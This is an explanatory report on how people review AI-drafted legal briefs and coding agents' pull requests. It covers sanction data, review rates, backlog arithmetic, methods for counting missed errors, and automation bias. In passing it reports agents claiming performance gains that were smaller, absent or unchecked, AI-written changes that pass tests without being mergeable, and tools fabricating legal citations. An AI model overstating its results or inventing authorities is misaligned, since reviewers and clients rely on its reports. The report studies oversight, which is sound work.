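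Opposing lawyers are a useful extra check because they have a strong incentive to look for mistakes. They found the errors in *Leiske* within five days. Courts have begun to expect them to catch such errors. ABA Journal describes a California appeal in which the court fined one side's lawyer $10,000 over fabricated citations but refused to award attorney fees to the other side, partly because its lawyers had not told the court about the fabrications.

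### Counting the errors that courts notice

Charlotin's database contained 2,334 cases by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The cases come from dozens of countries, with the best coverage in the United States, where court records are easier to get. They include warnings as well as fines, and most of the people involved are not lawyers. In October, Vaquill analyzed the 1,492 US entries and found that 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

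The quarterly totals for all cases are falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. Charlotin credits better AI models and tools for most of the drop, and does not consider the total very large. Late entries may erase some of the drop. The database grew by 150 cases between October 10 and late November, but the fourth-quarter total is only 117, so at least 33 of the additions were decisions from earlier quarters.

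Every entry in Charlotin's database is an error that someone caught. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many filings lawyers prepared with AI and how many errors went unnoticed, and nobody records either number. Charlotin states on the database's page that it does not track all fake citations. The database therefore can't show whether legal AI is safe or dangerous, or whether lawyers check AI-drafted briefs better than they did two years ago.

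*Flow-by-Flow* expresses the difficulty as a formula: the number of errors an institution sees equals the number of submissions, times the chance that a submission contains an error, times the chance that someone detects it. A drop in any of the three lowers the count. Suppose 1,000 briefs a year contain a false statement of law from an AI tool. If judges and opponents notice 40% of them, the database gains 400 cases. If the next year's errors are harder to spot and they notice 30%, it gains 300, and 100 more errors go unnoticed than the year before.

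Errors seem to be getting harder to spot. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, quotes the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, as saying in February that the problem now often appears as false quotations or false statements of law. Those take longer to expose than a case that doesn't exist. Better tools probably have reduced the number of invented cases, as Charlotin says, but the count would also fall if some of those errors had only changed into a form that courts miss.

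Other countries' figures have the same gap. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases this year with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 cases in October by covering the whole United Kingdom and including suspected cases.

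### Who answers for a missed error

In American federal courts, the lawyer who signs a brief is responsible for it. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the lawyer certifies by signing that they have made a reasonable inquiry and believe the legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it. Judge Castel's remark about fake opinions refers to this rule. A lawyer can't pass the duty to a colleague or a vendor. American Inns of Court's *Ethical Pitfalls in the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* describes courts that refused to excuse lawyers for relying on other people's research and held that the checking "cannot be delegated to a software program".

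The American Bar Association applied the profession's ethics rules to generative AI (GAI) in Formal Opinion 512 (2024). Vaquill quotes its advice that the right amount of verification "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task". A lawyer may therefore check a list of dates less thoroughly than a brief, but the opinion sets no numerical target. Under the opinion, managers should also set clear policies on AI use. The opinion is advisory because each state adopts and enforces its own rules.

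The Association's Model Rule 5.1 requires partners and supervising lawyers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the lawyers under them follow the rules, and Rule 5.3 does the same for assistants who aren't lawyers. Thomson Reuters argues that Rule 5.3 covers AI as well as people, and that human review of legal AI is therefore an obligation and not just a design choice. The company sells a product built around such review, but its reading of the rule is common.

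Supervisors are not automatically responsible for every mistake. Under the model rules, a partner is responsible for someone else's violation if the partner ordered or approved it, or learned of it in time to limit the harm and failed to act. A firm with reasonable policies may avoid punishment even when the individual lawyer is punished. In *Leiske*, the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees, and the lawyer at fault chaired its AI subcommittee. Brinsa reports that the court did not punish the firm but ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 personally.

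The High Court in England took a similar position in *Ayinde* (2025). It held that lawyers who research with AI have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before using them, and warned that those who don't could face referral to their regulator or contempt proceedings. The duty also applies to the state's lawyers. In 2026, a senior crown prosecutor cited an invented precedent to the High Court, and two judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory". According to a Guardian report quoted in the guest post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), the reference came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. The prosecutor may not have set out to use AI, so a policy on approved tools might not have helped.

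### Whether the duty makes lawyers check

The argument for personal responsibility is that it gives reviewers a reason to care about errors that get past them, whereas Lijo's model assumes they already care. A lawyer who could lose money, a client or the right to practice can't avoid that risk by blaming the software. This responsibility also gives junior and local lawyers grounds to refuse to sign anything they haven't had time to read.

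Lawyers can limit the damage from errors that escape review by admitting them, because judges treat lawyers who do so more leniently. In *Lnu v. Blanche* in June 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined two immigration lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practicing before it for six months. The court said the penalties might have been lighter if they had disclosed the AI use and apologized earlier. In *Couvrette*, the lawyers deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law they supposedly established. The court called this a coverup, and by Vaquill's count the bill came to $110,204, the largest for an American lawyer in the database.

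Lawyers have known about the risk of AI-fabricated cases since 2023, yet some still cite them in filings. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, notes that the problem has persisted despite judges' standing orders, formal ethics opinions and training courses. The annual number of American lawyers in Charlotin's database grew about ninetyfold between 2023 and 2026, even though the penalties were in the news.

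AI use grew enormously over the same years, which weakens this reply. In a survey that Hicks cites, 96% of summer associates (law students who work at firms between academic years) said they used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. If AI-assisted filings rose a hundredfold from 2023, a ninetyfold rise in cases would mean that lawyers had become slightly more careful or their tools slightly better. Without knowing how many filings used AI, we can't tell from the number of cases whether sanctions deter anyone. But the cases do show that a duty to review isn't enough to make review happen.

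The usual fine is also small compared with the value of the time it takes to check a brief. Vaquill found a dollar figure in 158 of the 587 lawyer entries, with a median of $3,000, and a professional sanction in 116. A lawyer whose time is worth $400 an hour saves $3,000 by not spending seven and a half hours reading 30 cases. The lawyer can save that time on every brief and is penalized only if someone notices. Suspension and public embarrassment are far worse than the fine, so the real deterrent is stronger, but a lawyer on a fixed fee still has a financial reason to skim.

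The same lawyer has almost no reason to skip the existence check, which takes half an hour at most and prevents the error that courts punish most readily. A new rule in one US state reinforces this by requiring filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited", UNC Law Library reports. Anyone can prove in a minute that a case doesn't exist, but it is much harder to show that a lawyer accepted an agent's weak argument without thinking about it, or never looked for a better case. Sanctions therefore push lawyers hardest toward the check that software already does well, and much less toward the reading and judgment that only lawyers can supply.

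Contracts and private advice mostly lack even that pressure. An opponent and a judge were going to read the supplier's brief within weeks. If the agent had instead drafted the supplier's next contract and left out the clause on late payment, nobody outside the firm would have had a reason to point out the omission, and the supplier might have discovered it only when another customer stopped paying.

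## Reviewing code

Software teams usually find mistakes sooner than lawyers who draft contracts, because they can run code before anyone depends on it and monitor it afterward. Human review is one of several stages at which they can stop a bad change.

### From separate branch to rollback

In the earlier example, a company asked an agent to fix wrong totals on its invoices. Suppose the billing program has been adding sales tax before subtracting discounts, and the agent reverses the order. The agent works on a separate branch, so the company keeps using the existing program while it checks the new version. After someone merges the change, the company can use a staged release, giving the new version to a small share of its customers before everyone else. If something goes wrong, it can roll back to the previous version.

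| Stage | An error it can stop | An error that can get through |
|---|---|---|
| Separate branch | Half-finished code reaches customers | The agent does harm outside the code, such as deleting data |
| Automated tests | Refunds come out wrong, and a test covers refunds | Refunds come out wrong, and no test covers them |
| Diff | The agent has also changed the shipping rates | The same tax bug exists in a file the agent did not touch |
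| Human review | One customer's contract requires tax on the full price | The reviewer doesn't know about that contract |
| Merge | A colleague has edited the same lines in the meantime | A colleague has fixed the same bug elsewhere, so the program now subtracts the discount twice |
| Staged release | The program crashes for the first 1% of customers | The first 1% get wrong totals and nobody notices |
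| Rollback | The fault would have affected more invoices | Customers have already paid the wrong amounts |

Tests and staged releases catch crashes better than they catch wrong answers that look normal. An invoice with the wrong total still prints without an error. To catch the mistake, either the person who writes the tests or the person who reviews the change has to know what the total should be.

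A reviewer also has to know the parts of the project that the diff leaves out. In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Farrag (2026) searched 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests. In 6.5% of them, the reviewer named an existing part of the project outside the change. In one case, an agent had edited the instructions for a function, and the reviewer pointed out that people more often use another version of the function, in a file the agent had not touched. Farrag's method misses many such comments, so the true share is probably higher. These comments were more common in larger projects, on both people's and agents' pull requests.

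Rolling back restores the code but not the data the code has changed. Suppose the agent's fix also recalculates every total in the company's database and overwrites the old ones. If the new totals are wrong, last week's code will still use them after a rollback. The company could restore last week's backup, but it would then lose this week's orders unless it had another record of them. If the fix deleted a column that the old program reads, the old program might not run. A safer change puts the new totals in a separate column and leaves the old ones alone for a few weeks. A reviewer who is short of time should therefore read the lines that alter stored data before the lines that alter a calculation.

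Leaked data is even harder to recover. If the new code writes customers' addresses to a public log, the company can remove the faulty line, but it can't retrieve the copies that strangers have made. If the code leaks a password, the company can at least replace it. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, looked for text that resembled a password or access key in the lines that pull requests added. It appeared in 0.9% of the agents' pull requests and 2.2% of the human ones, so people's code may need this check more than agents' code does.

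### How much human review takes place

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents on GitHub, all from repositories (stored projects with their history) that at least 100 users had bookmarked. They also compared agents' and people's pull requests in repositories for which they had both.

| | Agents, all repositories | Agents, repositories with both | People, repositories with both |
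|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61% | 29% | 35% |
| Of those with a review: AI only | 59% | 58% | 53% |
| Of those with a review: people only | 10% | 8% | 25% |
| Of those with a review: both | 31% | 34% | 22% |
| Any recorded human part, of all pull requests | 16% | 30% | 31% |

The first column suggests that people rarely check what agents write. The other two suggest that, within the same projects, people take part in reviewing agents' changes about as often as human ones. The columns differ because most of the agents' pull requests came from repositories outside that comparison. The paper's counts imply that about 74% of those pull requests had no recorded review. People may rarely review any code in these repositories, but the comparison includes no human pull requests from them, so it can't show whether this is the case.

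The 61% figure also depends heavily on how people used one product, OpenAI's Codex, which opened almost two-thirds of the 33,596 pull requests. Kraishan, who used the same set, found review records for about 5% of Codex's pull requests, compared with about 51% of GitHub Copilot's.

Agents' changes are less often reviewed only by humans (8%, against 25% for human changes), mainly because an AI reviewer more often comments as well. People do seem to comment differently on agents' changes. About 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on human pull requests. Someone who types such an instruction may have studied the code or may only have seen an error message. Even the remaining comments include some as brief as "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me").

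GitHub's records don't show how carefully anyone read the code. A maintainer, one of the people who decide what goes into a project, can study every line and merge the change without commenting, and Duma and colleagues would count it as unreviewed. Another maintainer can approve a change with a friendly comment after reading only the title. The developer who gave the agent its task may also have checked the code before the pull request was opened.

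Those pull requests date from 2025, and human review of agents' code has since become more common. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that the share of agents' merged pull requests without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to nearly the human rate of about 14% by early 2026. However, for 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who looked at the change was the one who had asked for it. By comparison, 21.5% of human pull requests had no second reader.

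Agents' changes get more independent review than human ones if the developer who instructed the agent counts as a reviewer, and less if not. GitHub takes the stricter view that a required approval must come from someone else. This seems right, because a developer who misunderstood the problem when instructing the agent is likely to misunderstand it again when reading the result. The rise in human review is not universal, since such review became less common at the company He and colleagues studied.

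### What happens to the changes

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) matched 567 Claude Code pull requests from early 2025 with human-written ones by the same developers in the same projects. Maintainers accepted 83.8% of Claude Code's pull requests and 91.0% of the human ones. Of those accepted, 54.9% of Claude Code's and 58.5% of the human ones needed no revision. When people revised Claude Code's work, almost half of the revisions included a bug fix, so review was catching errors as well as matters of style.

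Acceptance rates vary widely between agents. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) reports that maintainers of popular Python projects merged 90% of Codex's pull requests and 38% of Devin's. They also merged simple, self-contained work such as documentation and build settings more readily than changes that required knowledge of the whole system. A high rate can mean that an agent is good, that its users give it easy work, or that maintainers don't review its work closely.

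Rejection of an agent's pull request is not good evidence that the agent made an error. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 717 closed pull requests. Of the 353 that maintainers had rejected, only 35.7% contained a clear failure by the agent, such as a failing test. Another 31.2% were rejected for other reasons, such as duplicating other work, and 33.1% had no visible reason for rejection. Of the 364 that were merged, reviewers had asked for revisions or corrected the code in 15.4%, while 79.1% were merged without any visible correction. This last group may have needed no correction, or reviewers may have missed the faults.

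Later bugs provide a better test. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with 2,275 from people. They searched each project's history for commits that fixed a bug, using words such as "crash" or "broken", then traced the repaired lines back to the commit that had introduced them. They split each project's period of agent use into quarters, and in every quarter a smaller share of the agents' pull requests than of the people's had introduced a bug. The difference was statistically significant only in the last quarter, and even then it was too small to matter much. So the merged agent changes were about as likely to introduce a bug as the merged human ones.

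That does not prove that agents write code as well as people do. Developers mostly gave the agents repetitive, well-defined tasks, which leave less room for error. The comparison also leaves out bad changes that reviewers stopped and bugs that nobody has found yet. The comparison is better evidence about the combination of agent, tests and reviewers than about the agent alone, and a company deciding whether to use an agent needs to know how that combination performs.

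Kraishan followed merged changes for 90 days and found larger differences between agents than between agents and people. A later commit labelled as a revert touched the main file of 11.5% of human changes, 6.1% of Codex's and 14.5% of Devin's. The rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were statistically indistinguishable from the human rate. This measure is rough because the later commit may have reversed a different change to the same file, and a team can rewrite bad code without calling it a revert. The changes date from December 2024 to July 2025, so the ranking may not hold for current versions of the agents.

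Vendors' figures can look much worse. LeadDev's *Use of AI has us creating more code than we can review* (2026) cites a CodeRabbit report of 10.83 issues per AI-generated pull request, about 1.7 times the 6.45 per human one. CodeRabbit sells an AI tool for reviewing code, so it benefits if customers believe that AI code needs more review. Its sample was also small, at 470 pull requests.

CodeRabbit's count doesn't necessarily contradict the studies of later bugs. It covers any issue in a pull request, including code that works but would be hard to maintain, whereas the other studies count merged changes that someone later had to repair. AI code could contain more small faults without causing more known bugs. A buyer should ask any vendor how it defines a defect and at what stage it counts defects.

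### Code that passes its tests

Tests take the least effort of any check in the process, and two studies show how much they leave for people to find. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports an experiment by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. The experiment drew on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses automated tests to grade models' fixes for real problems in open-source projects. METR asked four maintainers from three of those projects to review 296 AI-written changes as they would at work, without telling them whether a person or a model had written each one.

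The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. Reviewers evidently disagree about what is good enough, so METR used this 68% as the standard:

adjusted acceptance rate = share of the model's changes accepted / 0.68

If maintainers would accept 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted rate is 50%. After this correction, roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests were still not good enough to merge. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or did not solve the problem.

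METR warns against reading this as a limit on what AI can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually get comments and try again. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. The maintainers also worked without the automated checks they normally use. But the study shows that a company that merged whatever passed its tests would have accepted many changes that an experienced maintainer would have sent back.

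A maintainer can also approve a change that doesn't do what it promises. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,262 changes in which agents tried to make software faster or less wasteful. Maintainers merged 57% of the changes they had decided on. Only 11% of the changes studied included a performance test. An ordinary test can confirm that a program still gives the right answer, but not that it runs faster.

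The researchers ran 30 of the merged changes themselves. Of these, 18 delivered the improvement the agent had claimed, 3 delivered a smaller one, and 9 brought no significant gain or made the program worse. In 14 of the 30, the program also behaved differently on inputs the tests did not cover. The researchers chose changes that included edits to tests, so these shares may not apply to agents' performance work in general.

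In one example, Devin reported that it had cut a calculation for an appointment-booking program from about 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds. One maintainer tightened the time limit in the new test, a second approved the change, and the first merged it just over an hour after Devin had submitted it. By the usual measures this was a careful review, with two people and a useful correction. The speedup may well be real, but nobody reported running the measurement again, so the record doesn't show that anyone checked the main claim.

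Reviewers' decisions seem to depend more on trust than on evidence. They accepted about a third of changes from agents with a poor record or none in a repository, and 70% from agents with a good one. Changes that came with tests were accepted no more often than others. Relying on a track record saves time and makes sense if the earlier successes were real. But if nobody measured the earlier changes either, an agent can build up a good record from claims that nobody checked.

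### How developers check an agent's work

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise coding agents. Much of the supervision took place before the agent wrote any code. Developers listed files the agent must never delete, wrote down the project's rules, and worked out a plan with the agent. Many divided large jobs into small pieces that they could test separately. One sometimes wrote the hardest lines by hand and let the agent do the rest.

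Few of the developers watched the agent while it worked. At most they glanced at its log, or became suspicious when a run took unusually long. The researchers suspect this was because the tasks were small and finished quickly. Correcting an agent halfway through worked badly, and one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

Reading the finished code took the most effort. Developers found it slower to read than their own code, and there was a lot of it. How closely they read depended on what the code was for. One developer, who worked on part of a larger system, read and approved every line because colleagues would rely on them to know how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. When a reviewer asked for a correction, the agent might also change other parts of the code, so the reviewer had to read all of it again.

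The developers used four shortcuts to cope. Some checked the agent's plan and assumed that the code followed it. Some took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Others skimmed the code, the agent's summary or a diagram for anything odd. When the work was unfamiliar, they trusted the agent. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the code "looked legit".

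Each shortcut catches some errors. Skimming can reveal an unnecessary function, and a failed test shows the reviewer where to look. The METR and performance studies show that tests alone are not enough, especially if the agent wrote them, since it may have misunderstood the task in the same way when writing the code and the tests. One developer proposed that people should take full responsibility for the tests and then ignore the code. Someone would still have to think of every case that matters, so the review work would move to the tests. Another developer asked a second agent and trusted the answer if both agreed, but this fails when both make the same mistake.

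Twelve of the 17 developers interviewed in July and August 2025 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The interviews can't show how common these habits are. But the researchers chose experienced people at well-funded companies, who probably understand agents' weaknesses better than most users do. The developers defend the shortcuts as a necessary response to having more code than anyone can read, and the amount of code waiting for review supports that defense.

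### When changes arrive faster than people can read them

Suppose five engineers can each spend two hours a day on review, and each pull request takes 30 minutes to review. They can review 20 a day. Before the team used agents, it received 16 a day and kept up. Now it receives 24, so the backlog grows by 4 a day. After two working weeks, 40 pull requests are waiting, and a new one waits two days for review. After twelve weeks, the backlog is 240 and the wait is 12 working days.

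Waits grow well before the team reaches its limit. If pull requests arrive at random and some take much longer than others, a standard formula from queueing theory gives a rough average wait in working days:

λ / (μ(μ − λ))

Here λ is the number of pull requests that arrive per day and μ is the number the team can review per day. At 16 a day, the average wait is 16 / (20 × 4), or 0.2 days. At 19 a day, the average wait is 19 / (20 × 1), or 0.95 days. The team gets 19% more pull requests, but the average wait is almost five times as long. At 20 or more a day, the formula no longer applies, because the queue never stops growing.

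Second readings make this worse. If half of the pull requests go back to the agent once, and the reviewer then rereads the whole change, each pull request takes an average of 45 minutes to review. The team can then finish only about 13 a day, too few even for its old workload. To clear 24, the engineers would have to cut each reading from 30 minutes to about 17. By Lijo's search formula, if an error takes 15 minutes to find on average, the chance of finding it in a single reading would fall from 86% to about 67%.

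A team can avoid this by limiting how many unreviewed pull requests its agents may have open. Work still queues up, but as unstarted tasks, which the team can change or cancel without wasting any work. The agents also can't build new code on top of code that a reviewer later rejects. The drawback is that the agents are idle for part of the day, which a manager who paid for them may not like.

Public data on waiting times do not show a backlog of this kind, although the data are old. Kraishan measured how long agents' pull requests waited for a first human review. The median was 12.6 hours for Claude Code and between 1 and 4 hours for the other agents. Claude Code's pull requests were also far larger, with a median of 495 changed lines compared with 61 to 96 for the others, and people may put off reading large changes. The waiting-time medians exclude pull requests that no person reviewed,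 so they would miss the changes that waited longest.

Maintainers tend to merge agents' changes faster than human ones. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found a slight difference, while Agarwal and colleagues found that maintainers merged agents' changes several times faster. This could be because the changes are simpler, or because people read them less carefully. A team with a short review queue should find out which before concluding that it has enough reviewers.

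People inside companies do describe a shortage of review time. Boonstra (2026), a software engineer in Google's Office of the CTO, says the bottleneck has moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it, as Pereyra saw at Harvey. But only 29% of respondents to LeadDev's 2026 survey said that reviews take longer with AI, while 24% said they take less time and 47% saw no change. Among respondents whose organizations still require a person to review every line of AI code, 38% were spending more time on review than before.

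### Human involvement at the AI laboratories

The companies that build AI models have gone furthest in letting AI write their code, but they still have people direct and check the work. Google says AI generates 75% of its new code and human developers then review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. The share was 25% in October 2024.

Google DeepMind has reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, October 2026). An essay on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), explains the figure. By September, AI was completing 91.3% of the code changes, but only 11.9% of the requests to merge code were "fully autonomous", meaning that a person had given the agent fewer than three rounds of instructions. In the other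 88.1%, people set the direction, corrected the agent repeatedly or rewrote important parts by hand.

These figures are compatible because an agent can write nearly all of the code while a person makes many of the decisions behind it. The 88% suggests that the most advanced users of coding agents still save less human effort than the 91.3% would imply.

DeepMind's figure classifies code changes by how many instructions the agent needed, not by whether anyone reviewed them. If an engineer guided an agent through five rounds of instructions and merged the result without reading it, the change would count as having human involvement. A change that took one instruction would count as fully autonomous even if two engineers then spent an afternoon checking it.

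## Measuring what reviewers miss, and keeping them able to find it

Counts of approvals don't show whether reviewers catch errors. Suppose a lawyer approved 940 of an agent's last 1,000 contract markups and sent back 60, all of which contained serious errors. The approval record would be the same whether those 60 were the only markups with serious errors or 300 markups had them and the lawyer missed four out of five.

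To tell these cases apart, the firm has to count the errors the lawyer missed. It can plant errors, have someone recheck a sample of the work, or give the same work to two reviewers and compare what they find.

### Three ways to count missed errors

The firm can seed errors in a few of the agent's markups, for example by changing a liability cap from $500,000 to $5 million, and mix these markups with the reviewer's ordinary work. The share of seeded errors that the reviewer finds is an estimate of the detection rate. A useful estimate requires many seeded errors. If a reviewer finds 18 out of 20, the measured rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. The firm in the earlier contract example broke even at about 70%, so this result doesn't quite rule out a loss. Finding 45 out of 50 would narrow the interval to between 78% and 97%.

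The estimate also depends on which errors the firm plants. A wrong number is easier to invent and to spot than a missing clause. The best source is probably real errors from the agent's earlier work. Someone also has to keep a list of the seeded errors and remove them all before the work goes out, because a planted fake citation left in a brief would be as harmful as any other fake citation. Mitchell and colleagues suggest treating a missed seeded error as a signal that the reviewer needs a break, a change of task or retraining. They warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure can lose its value once people work toward it. A reviewer whose pay depended on catching seeded errors might learn to look mainly for those and overlook other kinds.

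Blind re-review uses the agent's real errors. A second lawyer checks a random sample of the contracts without knowing what the first one decided. Suppose the second lawyer rechecks 100 of the 940 approved markups and finds serious errors in two. That suggests about 19 errors among all 940, so the first lawyer caught 60 out of about 79, or 76%. But with only two errors in the sample, the true detection rate could be from about 48% to 96%. Each recheck also takes as much work as a full review, and any errors the second lawyer misses make the first lawyer's estimated detection rate too high.

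The third method compares two reviewers who check the same work independently. Suppose one finds 12 errors and the other finds 10, with 6 in common. The second reviewer found half of the errors that the first one found. If the second reviewer also found half of all the errors, then there are 20 in total:

12 × 10 / 6 = 20

One reviewer found 12 errors and the other found 10, with 6 in common, so together they found 16 different errors and probably missed about 4. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next. The estimate is rough when the numbers are this small. With 5 errors in common, the estimated total would be 24 instead of 20, and with 7 it would be about 17.

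The calculation assumes that an error the first reviewer missed is no harder for the second to find than one the first reviewer caught. But two lawyers with the same training are likely to miss the same things. Suppose the work really contains 30 errors, and 10 of them are missing clauses that neither lawyer would think to look for. The lawyers could still find 12 and 10 of the other 20, with 6 in common. They would estimate that 4 errors remained when the true number was 14. The estimate of remaining errors is therefore usually too low. Reviewers with different backgrounds make it more reliable, unless they split the work. If one reads only the figures and the other only the legal terms, they will have few errors in common and the estimate will be too high.

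### How many clean drafts justify less checking

A firm may also want to know when an agent is good enough to need less review. If the agent errs at rate q, the chance that k randomly chosen drafts are all free of errors is (1 − q)^k. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below q, the firm needs enough clean drafts to bring this chance down to 5%, which gives

k = ln 20 / −ln(1 − q) ≈ 3/q

In Lijo's example, checking stops being worthwhile below an error rate of about 0.85%. To show that an agent is below that rate, auditors have to check 352 drafts and find no errors, which takes 88 hours at 15 minutes per draft. If they find one error, they need to check about 560 drafts in total, with no other errors.

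An agent can easily fail this test even if it is good enough. If its true error rate is 0.5%, it will produce 352 clean drafts in a row only about 17% of the time. A draft counts as clean if the auditor finds nothing wrong with it, so if auditors find only a third of the errors, the firm needs three times as many drafts, or more than 1,050. The result also applies only to the model and the kind of task in the audit, so a firm that switches to a new model has to start again.

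### What careful reviewers miss without AI

A detection rate as low as one third is a reasonable guess. Medical journals have tested their peer reviewers, the scientists who check papers before publication, by planting errors in manuscripts. Baxt and colleagues (1998) sent a fictitious paper containing ten major errors to reviewers for the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, and the 203 who reviewed it found about a third of those errors.

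Schroter, Black and colleagues ran a larger trial at the BMJ, a general medical journal, described in *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004). They disguised three published papers and added nine major and five minor errors to each. Between 418 and 522 reviewers read each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that reviewers of the first paper found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, or 29%.

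After the first paper, one group of reviewers attended a full-day workshop, another received a self-teaching package, and a third had no training. On the second paper, two to three months later, the trained groups found an average of 2.96 and 3.14 major errors, while the untrained group found 2.13. By the third paper, about six months after that, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Even the best group found only 37% of the major errors on that paper. Yet 81% of those who attended the workshop and answered a questionnaire thought it would improve their reviews.

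The reviewers in the BMJ trial did not rush, spending nearly two hours on a paper on average, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*. The review pooled four trials of training, mentoring and feedback and found no effect on the quality of reviewers' reports, although the trials' results differed and the estimate was imprecise.

The BMJ reviewers knew they were in a study and were unpaid, so they may have tried less hard than usual. Some may also have stopped listing errors once they had enough to reject the paper. But stopping early can't explain all the misses, because reviewers who didn't reject the papers found even fewer errors. Some reviewers realized the papers had been tampered with and looked harder, which would raise the detection rate.

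Reviewers were also particularly likely to miss errors about the context of the study, whereas more than 60% of those who rejected the papers noticed that the researchers had assigned patients to groups in a biased way. Two such reviewers would have tended to miss the same errors, so comparing the lists of errors they found would have underestimated how many remained.

Checking a medical trial is different from checking a contract, and an agent's errors may be easier or harder to find than these were. But a firm has no good reason to assume that its reviewers find 90% of errors without measuring it. In the contract example, if a reviewer found 29% of the errors, the firm would lose about $2,100 per contract.

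### Why detection can fall as agents improve

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained why better automation can make the person in charge of it less effective. The paper was about factories and aircraft, where engineers automate whatever they can and leave a human operator to watch the system and take over if it fails. Bainbridge argued that people do both jobs badly.

Automation can leave people to watch for something that almost never happens. Experiments on attention have shown that even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Managers sometimes tried to keep operators alert by making them write down the readings, but, as Bainbridge observed, "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Requiring reviewers to click to approve an AI agent's work may be no better at keeping them alert.

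The operator's other job is to take over when the system fails, which requires skills that the operator no longer uses. People retrieve knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results. Bainbridge warned that the first operators of automated plants were relying on skills from their years of manual work, and that later operators would never have had the chance to learn those skills. Similarly, a lawyer who wrote briefs for ten years before reviewing an agent's drafts can rely on skills that a new lawyer who has only reviewed drafts has had no chance to learn.

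Bainbridge also saw a problem that practice can't solve. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people, a person may have no way to tell which of its decisions are wrong. Bainbridge called checking them "an impossible task".

A contract stays still, unlike a dial, so its reader can go back to a clause or look up a source. The half-hour limit therefore applies more closely to approving actions, or to reviewing a long queue of similar drafts, than to reviewing one difficult brief. But rare errors are a problem in searching as well as in watching. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe et al., 2005), people looking for tools in cluttered pictures missed 7% of them when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. An agent that makes fewer errors could similarly lead its reviewers to miss a larger share of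 them, in addition to the sensible reduction in checking that Lijo's model predicts.

Automation bias can also cause reviewers to miss errors they would otherwise have caught. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes its two forms as following wrong advice and overlooking problems the machine did not flag. The review article *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured the first form. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

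| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experienced radiologists were better at resisting wrong suggestions, but they still misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with one. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice, not how a real product performs.

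Language models can mislead professionals in the same way, as they did in the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that language models' lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and that biased answers removed much of the benefit. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not prevent the drop.

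The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with help from an AI. They corrected fewer of its wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favorably.

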